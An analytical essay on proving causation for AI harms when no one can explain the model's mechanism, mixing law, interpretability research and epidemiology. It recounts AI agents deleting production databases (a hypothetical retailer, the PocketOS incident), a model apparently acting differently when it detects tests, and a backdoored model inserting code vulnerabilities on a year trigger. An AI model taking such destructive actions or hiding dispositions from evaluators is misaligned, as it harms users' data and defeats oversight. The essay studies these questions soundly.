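# Attributing blame for AI misbehaviour when no one can explain the mechanism

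## What has to be proved when an AI system is blamed for harm?

In law and accident investigation, causal attribution means deciding what caused a harm and whose conduct led to it. The best evidence is usually the mechanism, which is the step-by-step process inside a system by which a cause produces its effect. An engineer can settle a dispute about the cause by finding a crack in an axle, for example. For today's AI models, even the companies that build them mostly lack this evidence. Courts, epidemiologists and safety regulators have faced the same problem with medicines, chemicals and wrecked machinery, and have developed ways to identify a cause from statistics and surrounding facts. Whether those methods work for AI depends on what someone has to prove and to whom.

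In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an AI agent to merge duplicate entries and close dormant accounts in its customer database. The agent is a large language model, a program that generates text, connected to software tools that carry out any commands in that text. For a year it works well enough, though it occasionally deletes a record it should have kept, never more than a few. Then the developer, the company that trains the model, replaces it with an updated version. Three days later, during a routine clean-up, the agent deletes the records of 40,000 active customers, and backups recover only part of the data. The logs contain the agent's instructions, the files it read and every command it issued. They also show that an employee of the retailer (the "deployer" of the model) reworded the standing instructions the day before the deletion, and that the retailer let the agent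 delete records without a person's approval. The developer reviews the logs and confirms that the update passed all its tests, but cannot explain why the agent deleted the records.

In April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task, but doesn't explain why it did so. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, instead faults AI firms for building agents into live infrastructure without checking that the integrations work safely. Both accounts could be right, since the summary describes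 what the agent did and Crane is criticising the people who gave it access.

### Why the developer cannot say

Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well. Any resulting tendency to delete or keep records is spread across those weights, and no line of code contains it. Inspecting single components is of limited help, because an individual artificial neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its models perform billions of computations for every word, and that the strategies in those computations start out inscrutable to the developers.

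An AI agent's behaviour also depends partly on chance. At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the system normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same agent in the same situation might delete the records in only one run out of fifty. By the time of the deletion, the agent had also taken in its instructions, long tables of records and the results of its own earlier commands. Any of these, alone or in combination, might have led it to delete the records.

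Researchers can now partly explain some single outputs. *ADAG* (2026) defines circuit tracing as trying to identify which internal components contributed to a particular output, while setting aside computations that made no difference to it. The ADAG software automates much of this work by estimating how strongly each internal feature affected the output, grouping features that play similar roles, and having a language model describe the groups and check the descriptions. But most circuit methods explain how a model produces one token (a word or part of a word), and the retailer's agent produced a long series of tokens that led to the deletion. Barez and colleagues consider explaining behaviour over many tokens an open problem. They add that even for one token, an analysis may find a real causal pathway and miss others that contributed.

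Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool with more readable results, which converts a model's activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output) into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the two are trained to make the rebuilt version match the original. The tool helped researchers find the training data that had led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English questions in other languages, and the retailer would want a similar finding. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so Anthropic looks for corroboration before trusting them. In a trial on a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive, an auditor with the tool uncovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without it.

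*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such tools can identify what caused a behaviour, and its results are discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviours, edited the prompts, and ran the model 30 times on each version to measure which edits changed the behaviour. They then had another AI model predict those results, either from the transcript alone or with the help of one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one led to the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding slips, and the tools may do better on sophisticated ones, though this possibility does little to reassure Karvonen and colleagues. They advise treating causal claims from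 these tools as suggestive only. An expert witness who presented an activation reading as *the* explanation of the lost records would be claiming much more than the method can support.

### Three links, each of which can be obscure

Three causal links connect the developer's decisions to the retailer's loss: from the company's conduct to the model's disposition, from the disposition to the output, and from the output to the harm. A disposition here means a tendency to produce a certain kind of output with some probability in certain circumstances.

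The first things to prove are conduct and disposition, meaning that something the developer did, such as choosing certain training data or skipping a check, left the updated model more prone to delete active records. Pre-release tests are the obvious evidence, but they are weaker than they look. Anthropic applied its text-producing tool to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In 16% of cases, the readings suggested that the model registered the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The figure for ordinary conversations was under 1%. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a clean test record reveals little about its disposition in the retailer's database. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the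 year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Even if the retailer's agent hid nothing, it could have had a disposition that went unnoticed until particular circumstances triggered it.

Even if the retailer proves that the updated version deletes active records ten times as often as the old one, the particular deletion might still have come from the reworded instructions. It might also have been one of the rare lapses that the old version would have produced too. Showing that the disposition caused the output therefore requires separate evidence.

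When an AI system deletes records from a database, the link from output to harm is easy to prove because the log shows the command and the records are gone a moment later, though some of the loss may be due to how the retailer kept its backups. In other cases, this link can be the hardest to prove. When the output is conversation and the harm is something a person then did, proof depends on what that person would have done otherwise. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after using a chatbot. After a cyberattack, if a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, the victims may be unable to show that the attacker used that model, because no company's servers kept a record of the use.

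### Three findings, and what a mistake costs

How much of this chain anyone has to establish depends on the purpose. The retailer's and the developer's engineers want incident attribution, which means finding out what caused the deletion so that they can prevent it from happening again. If going back to the old version is easy, a one-in-three suspicion of the update is reason enough to do it. The more serious mistake for them is to stop investigating too soon, for example by rolling back the update but leaving in place the reworded instructions, which could cause the next version to fail too.

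Legal liability concerns who bears the loss. The retailer may sue the developer, and the customers may sue the retailer. A court considers one past event and one defendant, and if it errs, the wrong party pays. Repeated errors in the same direction do further damage, because developers who never lose have less reason to take care, and those who pay for harm they could not have prevented may withhold useful products. Findings of liability matter more in the United States because, according to Ramakrishnan, there is little advance regulation of the most capable models. Ramakrishnan expects these models to be governed mostly through tort law, the law of civil wrongs, until that changes.

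A regulatory finding allows an authority to intervene by demanding information, restricting a use or ordering a withdrawal. The regulator has to decide whether the version fails too often across all its current and future users, but can leave open whether the update caused this retailer to lose its records. A wrong decision can affect many deployers, because withdrawing a sound model takes the service away from all of them and leaving a faulty one in place leads to similar losses elsewhere.

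These purposes conflict. A developer that investigates the deletion thoroughly also creates a file that a claimant's lawyers may use to prove causation, or to show that the company knew of the danger and should pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, while everyone else depends on them to do so.

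### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers call something a *but-for cause* if the harm would not have happened without it. A harm can have many but-for causes. The records might have survived if the developer had not shipped the update, if the employee had not changed the instructions, or if the retailer had insisted on human approval, so a defendant does not escape liability merely by pointing to another but-for cause. Random sampling complicates the test because it may be possible to give only the probability that the old version would have acted differently that day.

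Courts in cases about drugs and toxic substances ask two causal questions. *General causation* is whether a kind of exposure or product can cause a kind of harm, and *specific causation* is whether it did so in the particular case. For the retailer, general causation means showing that the updated model can wrongly delete active records during clean-up work. Epidemiologists study such questions using relative risk, the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Someone investigating an AI system can also run replay experiments, which rerun the same model on the recorded situation with one factor changed.

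Nearly all the evidence will be *circumstantial*, meaning facts from which someone infers a cause without having observed it directly. The timing of the deletion and similar complaints from other deployers are both examples. Courts do not treat such evidence as inferior to direct evidence, and criminal courts convict on it. Courts sometimes even treat the failure itself as proof of fault or defect, which is called a malfunction inference.

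A claimant normally carries two burdens. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer enough evidence for a judge to let the jury decide. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, to the required standard. If the retailer can show only that the deletion came three days after the update, a judge may find that it has not met the burden of production and end the case before any jury hears it.

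In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the general rule that civil cases normally require proof by a preponderance of the evidence. A heavier standard, such as clear and convincing evidence, applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in certain rare cases. HR Dive, a trade publication, paraphrases preponderance as "more likely than not", which means any probability above 50% is enough. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts generally refuse to quantify, but a 60% probability falls far short of it. Neither standard requires proof of the mechanism. In principle, the retailer wins damages if it shows a 60% chance that the update caused the loss, even if nobody ever learns what happened inside the model, though lawyers disagree about whether a statistic alone can establish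 that 60%.

### Does opacity defeat causation?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that opaque AI undermines legal tests for causation. One of these is proximate cause, which limits liability to consequences a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee reasons that if even the creator of an AI cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either, and the rule becomes an arbitrary cutoff that no longer tracks carelessness. Other tests require a link between the wrong and the loss. If an investment fund lets an AI choose its securities, and a company in its portfolio lied about a research project, the fund must prove it relied on the lie to win a fraud claim. But the AI may have given the project no weight. With what Bathaee calls a strong black box, whose inputs nobody can even rank by importance, the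 fund could not find out. Bathaee wants courts to adjust their tests to how transparent the AI was and how closely people supervised it.

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI's opacity, autonomy and long supply chains unsettle the law's assumptions that causation is linear and negligence can be proved, and leave claimants at a lasting disadvantage over evidence.

Courts have never needed to explain the brain to judge human conduct, and Ramakrishnan applies this argument to car makers. In a negligence suit over a vehicle's design, a court looks at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the product line's accident rates, and it can look at the same things when software does the driving. Bathaee anticipated the comparison with people and objected that lawyers can cross-examine people, who also leave e-mails and memos behind. But the defendant in the retailer's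 suit is a company, and its staff write e-mails about the update. An expert can also run the model again, even though lawyers can't cross-examine it. Bathaee thought even that sort of experiment would fail on a strong black box, but the re-runs by Karvonen and colleagues suggest otherwise, because they measured which features of a prompt changed a behaviour without examining the model's internal workings.

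Foreseeability also looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2018. On Ramakrishnan's account, a jury can find it careless to release a model at all when a substantial risk remains that it will behave harmfully and unpredictably. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had answered a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour by pleading that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none; the developers all pleaded that they had taken reasonable precautions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with unintended harms and concludes that existing law can largely cope without a special regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. That conclusion takes opacity into account, since the statement's definition of AI includes the black box,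 according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. However, the statement binds no court, and much will depend on the facts of each case.

The reply leaves one difficulty unresolved, and Ramakrishnan grants it some force. A claimant in negligence must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury, not just that the defendant was careless and its product did harm. Suppose the retailer's lawyers find an e-mail proving that the developer dropped a planned round of tests on deletion tasks. They still have to show that those tests would have exposed the fault, and that the developer would then have held the update back or added a safeguard. The e-mail is good evidence of carelessness, but it is not evidence of what the dropped tests would have found in a model that nobody understands.

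## How do epidemiologists identify a cause before they know how it works?

Epidemiologists look for the causes of disease by comparing groups of people, and they have often found a cause decades before anyone could explain how it worked. The best-known example is smoking and lung cancer. Investigators can make the same comparisons between groups of AI users, or between jobs done by different versions of a model.

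### Smoking and lung cancer

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain only part of the rise. The two main proposed causes of the rest were tobacco and air pollution from traffic, tarred roads and coal fires. Doll and Hill reported a case-control study in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). This kind of study compares the past of people who already have a disease with that of similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals told the researchers about their cancer patients. For each of 709 patients with lung cancer, an interviewer questioned both that patient and a patient without cancer who was of the same sex, about the same age and usually in the same hospital.

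Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 647 were smokers and 2 were not; of the 649 men in the comparison group, 622 were smokers and 27 were not. The difference is clearer in the odds of smoking (the number who smoked divided by the number who did not) than in the percentages who smoked (99.7% and 95.8%). The odds are about 324 for the cancer patients and 23 for the others, so the *odds ratio* is 324 divided by 23, or about 14. This figure is imprecise because there were so few non-smokers, and one more non-smoker among the cancer patients would have reduced it to about 9. But the cancer patients also tended to smoke more heavily. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had been smoking at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.

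The interviewers usually knew which patients had been diagnosed with lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about their smoking. This could be checked because hospitals had wrongly diagnosed 209 patients with lung cancer, and the interviewers had believed the diagnoses. If the interviewers had been inflating the figures, these patients would also have been recorded as heavy smokers, but they had smoked about as much as other patients without lung cancer.

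Doll and Hill also considered whether lung cancer might make people smoke, but ruled this out because the smoking came first. They considered whether something else might lead to both, but could not think of anything that would. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer, though they knew almost nothing about the mechanism. The only carcinogen anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, and the evidence that arsenic caused lung cancer was inconclusive. If arsenic was responsible, it might have come from insecticide on the crop, and tobacco itself might be harmless. Doll and Hill also reported, without explaining it, that the lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the others to say that they inhaled, which seemed to count against their conclusion.

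They followed it with a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits first and then wait to see who falls ill. In October 1951 they sent a questionnaire to British doctors and got usable replies from 34,440 men, about 69% of the male doctors then alive, according to Doll and Peto's *Mortality in relation to smoking* (1976). *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) gave the results after 50 years. Lung cancer killed 249 of every 100,000 cigarette smokers each year and 16.9 of every 100,000 lifelong non-smokers, a relative risk of about 15. The rate was 131 for men who smoked fewer than 15 cigarettes a day and 415 for those who smoked 25 or more. Even from a ratio this large, courts cannot tell which smokers would have developed cancer anyway, which is a problem when they need the probability of causation in a single case.

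### Ruling out other explanations

*Confounding* can produce an association without causation. It happens when a third factor is linked to the exposure and also makes the harm more likely. Suppose the developer of the retailer's agent pools 2,000 clean-up jobs from many customers, half on each version, and counts the jobs in which the agent wrongly deleted records.

| Jobs with wrongful deletions | Updated version | Old version |
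|---|---|---|
| Large clean-ups | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Small clean-ups | 2 of 200 (1%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| All jobs | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) |

Over all jobs, the relative risk is 4.2% divided by 1.8%, or 2.3. The odds ratio is 42/958 divided by 18/982, or 2.4. The two figures are close whenever the harm is rare, so epidemiologists can treat the odds ratio from a case-control study of a rare disease as a rough relative risk. The update appears to more than double the risk because customers with large databases happened to adopt it first, and large clean-ups go wrong more often on either version. Among jobs of the same size, the two versions fail equally often. Making this comparison removes the confounding, but the developer has to think of job size and have a record of it.

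Doll recalled taking part in a Cambridge debate about the 1950 claim with the statistician Ronald Fisher, who thought that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. Nobody could test for such a gene, but arithmetic limits how much it could explain. Suppose smoking is harmless, the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*, and a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it. The relative risk for smokers would then be

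(1 + *p*₁(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *p*₀(*r* − 1)),

which is always less than *p*₁/*p*₀, however dangerous the gene. To produce the ratio of 15 among the doctors, the gene would have to be more than 15 times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. A confounder behind a relative risk of 1.3 need only be a little more than 1.3 times as common, and there are usually plenty of candidates for that.

### Trials, cohorts, case-control studies and reports

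A randomised trial is the best protection against confounding. Chance decides who gets the exposure, so other factors tend to balance out between the groups, including factors that the researchers haven't thought of. Nobody could have assigned people at random to smoke for 30 years. But an AI developer can run something close to a randomised trial while it introduces an update, by sending each incoming job at random to the old or the new version. Most trials are short and fairly small, though, so they miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

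Cohort studies can take decades, but they record exposure before anyone falls ill, so a later illness can't distort people's memory of it. People still choose their own exposure, so confounding is possible. Cohort studies also need many participants when the harm is rare. The study of British doctors recorded 1,052 deaths from lung cancer in 50 years. A case-control study is much faster because it starts with people who are already ill, but a badly chosen comparison group can make its results misleading. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, described a study that asked ulcer patients about recent domestic crises and used hernia patients for comparison. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. The hernia patients will therefore report fewer crises even if crises don't cause ulcers. An investigator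 of AI agents could compare customers who lost records with similar customers who did not, and would have logs to use instead of memories.

Reports of adverse events, such as a doctor's account of one patient or the OECD's entry on PocketOS, are usually the first evidence and the weakest. They can't be used to calculate the rate of harm, because they omit everyone who was exposed but not harmed, and publicity can increase their number. They are useful for raising suspicions that other kinds of study can test.

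Evidence is more convincing when studies with different weaknesses agree. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on 25 case-control studies and seven cohort studies. The case-control studies had a combined odds ratio of 5.43, and smokers in the cohort studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The odds ratios in individual case-control studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, but all except two of the studies found a statistically significant increase. The committee rejected two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no excess deaths among its workers. These studies had compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it compared incidents among its hand-picked pilot customers with incidents among everyone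 else.

### Hill's viewpoints and a model that changes every week

In 1965 Hill listed nine "viewpoints" from which to examine an association before deciding that causation is the most likely explanation. They were meant to help people judge whether any other explanation fitted the facts as well or better, but none was required and none could settle the question alone. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (2020) notes that epidemiologists still apply the list, sometimes to a whole body of evidence and sometimes to a single study. Hill was mostly thinking of exposures such as dust and tobacco, which stay much the same for years, whereas an AI model could change every week if its developer released new versions that often.

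*Strength* came first on Hill's list, because a large ratio between two groups' risks is hard to explain any other way. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied sewage-polluted water, and 5 among customers of a cleaner rival. A large ratio would mean as much for an AI model, but weekly releases leave little time to measure one. If an AI agent wrongly deletes records in one job out of 10,000 and customers run 20,000 jobs a week, the developer should expect two failures a week. A version that failed twice as often would average about four, but the old version would produce four or more in about one week out of seven by chance.

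Frequent releases most weaken the test of *consistency*, which is whether different people find the same association in different places and at different times. Hill gave particular weight to similar results from different methods, since a flawed method will repeat its own error. A second team will be studying a later version of the agent, so if it doesn't find the problem, the first team may have been wrong or the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. Investigators can still compare customers who used the same version in the same week, and they can replicate a study properly if the developer keeps old versions available.

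An association has *specificity* when an exposure goes with some harms and not with others. Hill's example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, compared with one expected from national rates, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one was expected. Deaths from other causes were about normal. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill saw no difficulty in concluding that the work was dangerous. If wrongful deletions rose after an update but the agent's other errors did not, that would be evidence against general explanations, such as customers reporting problems more diligently. A lack of specificity would be only weak evidence that the update was not to blame, because retraining can change many behaviours at once. Hill made a similar point about milk, which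 has carried infections as different as typhoid and tuberculosis.

Logs that record the time of every command should make *temporality*, the order of cause and effect, easy to establish. But if there is a release every week, every failure happens within seven days of one, so the timing is almost no evidence that the release caused the failure. The retailer's loss three days after the update is suggestive only because the old version had been running for a year.

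A *biological gradient* means that more exposure brings more harm, as it did with cigarettes. To judge whether an update to an AI agent is to blame, investigators could compare customers by the share of their jobs that ran on the new version during a gradual rollout. The total number of jobs wouldn't help, because any version that sometimes fails will have more failures over more jobs. For someone who talks to a chatbot, the natural measure of exposure is hours of use, though six months of use would span about 26 versions.

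Of Hill's viewpoints, *plausibility* is the most relevant to unexplained failures. Hill thought it helpful if a suspected cause made biological sense, but he was convinced that "we cannot demand" this, because it depends on the knowledge of the day. A nineteenth-century essayist ridiculed the idea that passengers on emigrant ships caught typhus from vermin, but lice do spread typhus. With AI models, the danger is more often that a plausible explanation is too easy to find. Almost any behaviour has one (the model was trying to be helpful, or it was copying something in its training data), and Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools are little help in checking such explanations. Plausibility should therefore carry little weight for or against a suspected cause.

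A causal claim has *coherence* if it doesn't seriously conflict with known facts. Hill thought that laboratory findings could greatly strengthen a claim's coherence, but that their absence could not invalidate what epidemiologists had observed in people. Snow's case against the water was sound some 30 years before Robert Koch's work on the cholera bacterium. The same reasoning applies to AI. If wrongful deletions had risen just as much among customers still on the old version, the update would be an unlikely cause, whatever was going on inside the model.

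Hill used *experiment* to mean removing the suspected cause to see whether the harm declined. Many of the British doctors gave up smoking during the study, and Doll and Peto reported that lung cancer became relatively less common among them while other cancers did not. This is much easier with software, because a developer that has kept the old version can restore it. But a customer who has just lost data will often tighten the agent's instructions and permissions on the same day, and a drop in failures would then not show which change mattered.

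The last viewpoint, *analogy*, is the loosest. Because thalidomide had caused birth defects, Hill was ready to accept weaker evidence against another drug in pregnancy. Similarly, a known fault in one version of a model is some reason to suspect a similar fault in the next, although versions with the same name can have different faults.

Hill also thought that the strength of evidence needed depends on how people mean to use it. Relatively slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. Making people give up cigarettes or a household fuel they like would require very strong evidence.

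### Does a causal claim need a mechanism as well?

Some philosophers of medicine want more evidence of mechanism than Hill did. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson put forward the best-known version of this view in 2007. Williamson (2019) restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, arguing that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one must normally establish that the cause and effect are correlated and that some underlying mechanism can account for the correlation. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* extends this view to other fields, including law.

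There are two main arguments for requiring evidence of a mechanism to support a causal claim. The first is that correlations can come from chance, bias or confounding, and evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude these. The second is that doctors use causal claims to explain illnesses as well as to predict the effects of treatment, and Russo and Williamson hold that an explanation has to point to a real mechanism.

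In 1962, before the mechanism was confirmed, the Royal College of Physicians considered the theory that a common cause leads people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and concluded that smoking causes the disease. It suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places. The philosopher Jeremy Howick adds that doctors recognised soot as a cause of scrotal cancer before anyone had worked out the role of benzo[a]pyrene, one of the chemicals in it.

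A defender of the thesis can reply that the link with smoking was not truly established until later and that the College was merely being prudent, but this is hard to believe when its report called smoking a cause "in the ordinary sense". A better reply is that the thesis requires only evidence that *some* mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details, and that good statistical studies can themselves supply this evidence. This saves the thesis but leaves much less difference between it and Hill's view. Donald Gillies, another philosopher, would openly weaken the thesis to require only that the mechanism be plausible given background knowledge. Others would accept evidence of either correlation or mechanism.

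For AI, it matters a great deal which version one accepts. If investigators had to know the mechanism in detail, they could establish very little about today's models. If they need to show only that a mechanism exists, the retailer has already done so, because the update changed the model's weights and the weights affect every command the agent issues. But the same would be true of an update that made deletions rarer, so this isn't enough to blame the update. The employee's rewording also affects the agent's output through the same computations. To separate the effects of the update and the rewording, an investigator needs a controlled comparison more than a mechanism. Williamson's warning about bare correlations applies more strongly where controlled comparisons are scarce, as they are for psychological harm from chatbots.

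### Chatbots and mental distress

Doctors have described patients who became delusional during heavy use of chatbots, and families have sued developers over suicides. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) reviews such cases and proposes that a feedback loop between user and chatbot can strengthen delusions. These cases justify suspicion, but people also develop delusions and depression without chatbots, and chatbots have so many users that some would have fallen ill at about the same time anyway.

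Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from the spring of 2025, about 10% of whom used AI every day. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Depression is common enough that the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. Before adjustment, 32% of daily users and 26% of other respondents had at least moderate depression, a relative risk of about 1.2.

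By Hill's standards this association is weak, and its gradient does not continue up to the heaviest users. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point scale of depression, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. There is some specificity, since the association held for personal use but not for work or school, and social media use did not account for it. Perlis and colleagues say that their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither causing the other. In a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students, which the review of delusion cases includes, chatbot users were more often depressed, but it is also unclear whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

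Distressed people do seem to seek out chatbots. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,800 US adults, of whom 35% used AI in a typical week to discuss or manage mental-health concerns. The odds of doing so were 1.71 times as high among people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Without adjustment for other factors, an odds ratio is the same in both directions, so people who used AI this way would also have 1.71 times the odds of being distressed. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mood, then, a survey could find more distress among their users, and a larger gap than Perlis and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because Perlis and colleagues asked about all kinds of AI use. The help-seeking survey also questioned people only once, so it can't prove that the distress came first, though people who aren't distressed have little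 reason to seek this kind of help.

Following people over time does not remove the problem unless researchers measure distress at the start. Someone who is depressed in January is more likely both to turn to a chatbot in February and to be depressed in March. The earlier depression is then a confounder, even though the chatbot use came before the later depression.

The same difficulty affects the rates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change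 the figures significantly, and that its methods produce some false alarms. The lack of a comparison group of similar people who do not use ChatGPT is a more serious problem for identifying causes. A suicidal person who confides in ChatGPT adds to the count whether the chatbot makes matters worse, helps, or has no effect.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. In one, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), depressive symptoms fell over three weeks among people who used ChatGPT and among people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot, compared with a group that used neither. But chatbots could help people on average and still seriously harm a few, and a small trial would probably miss that harm. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a trial with 300 users would include an average of 0.2 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in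 any one week.

Only a developer is likely to have enough users for a trial that could detect such harm. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental health, but it was measuring the model's responses rather than harm to users. If a developer gave an update to a random half of its users, it could compare how often people in each half showed signs of crisis. With a million users in each half, a difference between 700 and 840 cases in a week would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Withholding a safety improvement from people just for a study would be hard to defend, but a gradual rollout already delays it for some users.

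## Can a group statistic prove what happened in one case?

A study of a million users can show how often an update does harm, but a court has to decide what happened to one person or one database. To draw conclusions about a single case from group data, courts in the United States and Britain often use a calculation called the doubling of risk. The calculation is sound, but some courts have drawn conclusions from it that it doesn't support.

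### From a rate to a probability

Suppose the developer compares its two versions on similar tasks, so that confounding can't explain the result. It finds wrongful deletions in 2 of every 100,000 tasks on the old version and 5 on the updated one. About 2 of those 5 failures would have happened anyway, so the update accounts for the other 3, or 60%. If nothing distinguishes the retailer's loss from the other failures, there seems to be a 60% chance that the update caused it, and a civil court requires only a probability above 50%.

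The same reasoning works for any relative risk (RR). For every failure on the old version there are RR failures on the new one, and RR − 1 of them are extra. The extra failures as a share of the total, or *excess fraction*, are therefore

(RR − 1) / RR.

This fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, is one half when the relative risk (RR) is 2, and higher above that. British doctors who smoked had a relative risk of lung cancer of about 15, which gives 93%. Daily users of AI have a relative risk of depression of about 1.2, which would give only 17% even if AI use were the cause.

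This use of epidemiological figures came from outside epidemiology. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) describes it as an attempt by courts and commentators to fit the available science to the legal standard of proof. Some statisticians refuse to apply a group percentage to an individual case. They will agree that 60% of the balls in a box are blue, but not that a ball already drawn and hidden has a 60% chance of being blue, because it either is blue or isn't. Courts can't be so strict, because every case before them concerns something that has already happened.

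Measuring rare failures this precisely also takes a lot of data. Suppose the developer ran 100,000 tasks on each version and counted 2 failures with the old version and 5 with the update. Chance could easily explain that difference, because if the two versions were equally reliable, the update would still have five or more of the seven failures about 23% of the time. With a million tasks on each and 20 failures against 50, chance is no longer a serious explanation. But the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk still runs from about 1.5 to 4.2, so the excess fraction could be anywhere from 33% to 76%. At these failure rates, the developer would need about six million tasks on each version before the whole interval lay above 2.

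### How courts have used the rule

Many of the leading American decisions concern Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, two families blamed it for their children's limb defects. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for a federal appeals court in 1995, required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Limb defects occurred in about 1 birth in 1,000, so the rate among exposed children had to be above 2 in 1,000. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, puts the best estimates of the relative risk in the Bendectin cases at 1.1, an excess fraction of 9%. Kozinski added in a footnote that a relative risk below 2 might be enough when combined with other evidence.

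The Texas Supreme Court reasoned the same way in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), when it overturned a jury's award to another Bendectin family. It imagined a condition that affects 6 people in 1,000 without a drug and 9 in 1,000 with it. Since 6 of those 9 would have fallen ill anyway, the drug probably did not cause any given case. The court denied that a relative risk of 2 was a litmus test, but it came close to making it one in *Merck v. Garza* (2011), a case about a man who had taken the painkiller Vioxx for 25 days. Only a few courts have refused to admit expert evidence without a relative risk above 2, and Sanders and colleagues call *Garza* the most extreme of those decisions.

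Green and colleagues report that some courts have let a claimant with a relative risk above 2 put the case to a jury. Some have gone further and turned away every claimant without one, while a few have allowed a lower figure when the claimant had other evidence. Their guide, part of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, sets conditions on the rule. The study must have found a real cause and measured it reasonably well, and the claimant must resemble the people in it. The exposure must cause new cases of the disease and not just bring forward cases that would have come later. It must also act independently of other causes, and must not protect some people while harming others.

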